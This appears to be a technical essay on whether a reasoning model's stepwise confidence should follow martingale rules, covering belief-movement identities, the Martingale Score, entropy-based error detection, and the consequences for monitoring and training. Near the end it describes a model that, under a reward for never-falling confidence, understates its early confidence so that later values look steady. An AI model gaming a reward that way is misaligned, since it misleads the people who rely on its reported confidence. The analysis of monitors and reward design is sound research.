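A reasoner who expects to be more confident at the next step already has reason to be more confident now, so the confidence it expects to have next should equal its current confidence. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

It follows that well-founded confidence cannot change at all if it can never fall. If the next value is never below c_t, any chance of a rise would push the average above c_t. If confidence can fall, but never by more than ε, then a rise of at least J has a probability of at most ε / (ε + J). With ε = 0.2, a rise of 0.4 or more can happen at most a third of the time, so a reasoner who always obeys the no-sharp-drop property can rarely have a sudden insight.

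The restriction applies to the average over everything that might happen next, so well-founded confidence can still rise at every step of a single trajectory. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. With three weeks left and a 50% chance of a gaffe each week, an observer's confidence in a win goes from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2 to 1 if he makes none. With probability 7/8 he makes one, and the observer's confidence drops to zero.

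If confidence means the probability that the final answer will be correct given the text so far, the result applies even to a chain of thought about a mathematics problem, where no outside evidence comes in and a perfect reasoner would know the answer at once. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) call this probability the verdict in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They show that it is a martingale for any fixed way of continuing the text, even one that tends to turn correct answers into wrong ones, because an accurate forecast already accounts for that tendency.

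### How much confidence has to move

For a yes-or-no outcome, the quantity c(1 − c) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at c = 0.5 and zero at certainty. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

E[ Σ (c_(t+1) − c_t)² ] = E[ c_1(1 − c_1) − c_T(1 − c_T) ].

The proof uses the fact that, for a single change, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2c_t − 1)(c_t − c_(t+1)). At step t, the first factor is known and the second averages to zero, so their product averages to zero.

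Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the belief that both will land heads. The belief starts at 0.25. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0, a squared movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total squared movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose an honest reasoner starts at 0.5 and eventually reaches certainty. The squared changes in its confidence add up to 0.25 on average. If local smoothness caps each change at 0.1, each squared change is at most 0.01, so reaching certainty takes at least 25 changes on average. A random walk that goes up or down by 0.1 with equal probability takes exactly 25 on average. A nine-step answer has eight changes, and only 14% of these walks reach certainty by then. Even reaching 0.9 or 0.1 takes these walks 16 changes on average.

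If confidence must change by less than 0.5 at each step, no fixed number of steps can guarantee certainty. Just before becoming certain, the reasoner still thinks both outcomes are possible, so the next step must be able to take confidence to either 0 or 1, and one of these is at least 0.5 away.

The running example (0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90) fails both the smoothness and no-sharp-drop formulas. But it doesn't look irrational, because its squared changes sum to 0.27, close to the average of 0.24 for an honest reasoner who starts at 0.60 and eventually reaches certainty.

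The identity also gives a test for a large set of trajectories, which can detect either too much or too little movement. Local smoothness can only detect too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the identity test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over 3,000 people and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random errors with variance σ² in the recorded values complicate the test by adding 2σ² of excess movement per change.

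### Eventual confidence on questions that cannot be settled

A calibrated reasoner asked whether a fair coin will land heads stays at 0.5 however long it thinks. It fails ◇ (c > 0.8) with a robustness of −0.30, and it should fail, because claiming 0.8 on such questions would worsen its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.34.

Failures are also common on questions that reasoning can settle. Suppose an honest reasoner starts at 0.5 and its confidence exceeds 0.8 at some point in a share p of its answers. Each of those answers has more than an 80% chance of being right when the confidence passes 0.8, so correct answers from this group make up more than 0.8p of all answers. Only half of all answers are correct, so p must be below 0.625. The reasoner therefore fails eventual confidence at least 37.5% of the time.

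The same argument supports using the property as a sign of correctness. If confidence is well-founded, answers whose confidence ever exceeds 0.8 are right more than 80% of the time, even if that confidence later falls. Passing is therefore evidence that an answer is correct, but requiring every answer to pass would be a mistake.

### Which kinds of confidence the argument covers

These results are about the probability of one fixed claim. Most recorded trajectories measure something else, which is the best defence of the formulas.

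| What the values measure | What to expect from an honest forecaster |
|---|---|
| Chance that the final answer will be right | No predictable direction |
| Chance that one particular option is right | No predictable direction |
| Chance that the currently best option is right | Tends to rise |
| Chance of the option eventually chosen, traced back in time | Tends to rise |
| Average token probability of each step | No rule |

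Suppose a question has four equally likely options, and each step rules out one wrong option. Confidence in the best remaining option goes from 0.25 to 0.33 to 0.5 to 1, so it rises at every step while remaining well-founded. At the first step, confidence in any particular option has a 75% chance of rising to 0.33 and a 25% chance of falling to zero, as the theorem requires.

Yu and colleagues track the probability of the option that the model eventually chose. The model usually chooses an option because its probability has risen, so an upward trend partly reflects their decision to track the chosen option. This may explain why *The Cost of Reasoning* found that confidence grew similarly for right and wrong answers.

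Each average token probability is computed over different text, so there is no theorem for how these values should change, and a formula about them can't be a norm of rationality. The formula may still be a useful sign of error if tests on labelled answers confirm this.

Even well-founded confidence can change differently for right answers than for wrong ones. In the example of the check, confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for every answer that turns out right and falls from 0.6 to an average of 0.3 for those that turn out wrong, even though average confidence across all answers does not change.

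### How the chance of success changes along correct answers

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to well-founded confidence. They cut each chain of thought at 20 points, had the model continue 128 times from each point, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. They also proved that this share rises on average among chains that end correctly.

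Individual chains are much rougher. Bachmann and colleagues call a chain monotone if its chance of success never falls by more than 10 points between neighbouring cuts, which is the no-sharp-drop property with ε = 0.1. Among correct chains on AIME 2024, only 15% to 45% were monotone, depending on the model. Between 36% and 62% contained a jump of more than 40 points, and 5% to 41% contained a fall of at least 30 points. Chains for coding problems were monotone more often (42% to 73%).

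Sampling error accounts for some of the small falls. When the true chance stays at 50%, the difference between two estimates, each from 128 samples, has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a fall of 10 points is not unusual over 19 comparisons. But sampling error cannot plausibly explain the 40-point jumps. For many correct answers, therefore, the chance of success changes too abruptly to satisfy even a loose smoothness bound.

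Some of the jumps came when the model had a recognisable insight, such as noticing a symmetry in the problem, and some of the falls came when it tried an approach that failed. Bachmann and colleagues say the erratic curves go against their theorem, but the theorem is about averages and allows any single curve to fall.

### Predictable updates and the Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models update in a predictable direction. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read each reasoning step and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line to the updates:

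change in belief = M · (earlier belief) + constant.

M is the Martingale Score. When M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They tested six models with three kinds of prompt on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers.

With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a score of 0.103, a belief of 0.8 gains about 0.02 more per step than a belief of 0.6. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero.

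Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive scores, because an early rating that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which pushes M down. But a systematic error could explain them if models hedge in their opening sentences and the rater takes the hedging literally, since beliefs will then seem to grow more extreme even if they haven't changed.

On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a score of 0.04, forecasts were worse than always predicting 50%. The paper describes this correlation as holding across all setups, but its limitations section says the study did not demonstrate it for paper decisions.

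Entrenched beliefs can satisfy the STL formulas. For example, a belief that starts at 0.7 and creeps upward regardless of the evidence changes smoothly and never drops sharply. M also misses some predictable updates, because the fitted constant absorbs any drift that is the same for all beliefs. If every belief rose by 0.05 per step, M would be zero, although the updates would be completely predictable. A model whose beliefs never change also scores zero.

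### Whether sudden changes go with errors or corrections

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for sudden changes in the model's token probabilities. At each token they computed

I_t = D_t + H_t,

where D_t measures how much the distribution over possible next tokens differs from the previous one, and H_t is its entropy, which is high when the model is torn between many tokens. They scored each answer by its highest I_t. On the full GSM8K test set, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.64 to 0.71 across six models, and on HotpotQA, which tests questions that draw on several documents, it was 0.57 to 0.68.

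Strong instability was associated with errors. When Chen and colleagues tested its parts separately on 300 GSM8K problems with Llama-3.2-1B, the sudden changes contributed almost nothing to the result.

| Highest value of | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Change plus entropy | 0.657 |
| Entropy alone | 0.650 |
| Change in entropy from one token to the next | 0.563 |
| Change in the distribution alone | 0.511 |

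The measure in the third row is the closest to local smoothness, since it scores an answer by its largest jump, and it barely beats chance. The 95% interval for the first row runs from 0.553 to 0.756, so the exact gaps between rows are uncertain. Chen and colleagues suggest that using only the 50 most likely tokens may have hidden finer differences in the distribution.

Timing also mattered. In a separate run of 100 answers, Chen and colleagues recorded where I_t peaked, both over the whole answer and within the first 50 tokens.

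| Position of the peak | Whole answer: number | Whole answer: correct | First 50 tokens: number | First 50 tokens: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% | 13 | 54% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% | 34 | 47% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% | 53 | 28% |

Chen and colleagues call early peaks corrective and late ones destructive because they think a model needs time to recover. The second pair of columns controls for the trivial explanation that a late peak leaves no time to do so. But the late group in the first pair contains only 14 answers, two of them correct, and most answers with early peaks were still wrong. Chen and colleagues also infer corrections from timing and outcome, without checking whether the model fixed a mistake at the peak.

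A further comparison of 900 pooled answers suggests that a sudden drop in confidence is not in itself a sign of a wrong answer. At the peak, the most likely token's lead over the runner-up shrank more suddenly in correct answers than in wrong ones (by 1.82 versus 1.05 on a log scale). This fits Mallappa's finding that confidence dips at words such as "Wait" in both correct and wrong chains.

On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, the relationship reversed, and unstable answers were more often correct. The study counted only about eight of the 300 answers as correct, far fewer than guessing should give, so the reversal may be due more to how the study matched answers than to reasoning.

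### Steadiness as a learned sign

A steady fall in entropy sometimes predicts correctness. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* found that Qwen2.5-7B got 68.8% of GSM8K problems right when entropy fell at every step, compared with 46.8% otherwise. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. Keeping only the chains with a steady fall raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, while selecting by length raised it by 2.6, so length is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

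The pattern varies between models. *InfoDensity* (2026) reports that entropy also falls in incorrect answers from three of the models studied, though more slowly than in correct ones. In two Qwen models, entropy stays flat or rises slightly in incorrect answers to hard problems. A rule that treats falling entropy as a sign of success would therefore need fitting to each model.

### Consequences for scoring, monitoring and training

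If confidence were a perfect forecast given the text so far, temporal formulas would not improve scoring. Two answers that both ended at 0.8 would be equally likely to be right, even if one had dipped to 0.3 on the way, because the final value would already account for the dip. Formulas can improve a score only when the recorded confidence leaves out relevant information. Token probabilities clearly do, so mined formulas could help, but whether a dip counts for or against an answer should be learned from labelled answers. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues instead decided this in advance and smoothed out abrupt spikes before scoring.

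A drop in confidence is a poor reason for a monitor to stop a model. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into the reasoning of a small model at 90 points where it had the right answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the interruption (94.4%). A monitor that stopped the model when its current answer got worse would have prevented it from recovering.

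Forecasting whether the final answer will be correct is not enough to decide when to stop either. Two chains can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly while their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right, so stopping helps the first and hurts the second. Zhou and colleagues found that even a rule given the correct answers, which stopped each chain at its best point, raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, though it saved 39% of the tokens.

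In training, a reward for confidence that never falls encourages the model to understate its confidence early on. A model that is 90% confident at the first step risks a penalty if it later finds a mistake and lowers its confidence. It can reduce that risk by reporting 50% and raising the figure gradually, but the early values then mislead anyone who relies on them. Two recent methods reward a related pattern. *ETR* (2026) rewards entropy that falls from step to step while aiming to preserve correctness. *ERR+* (2026) found that entropy falls more sharply in correct answers and bases its reward on those drops. Both use entropy over next tokens, so they share the padding problem of rewards based on token probability.

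A safer reward would combine correctness with the Brier penalty, as described earlier, but average the penalty over all steps. The model's confidence would then have no predictable direction, even without a formula requiring this. Rewarding a Martingale Score of zero, which He and colleagues suggest trying, would not be enough by itself, because a model could achieve it by never changing its confidence.
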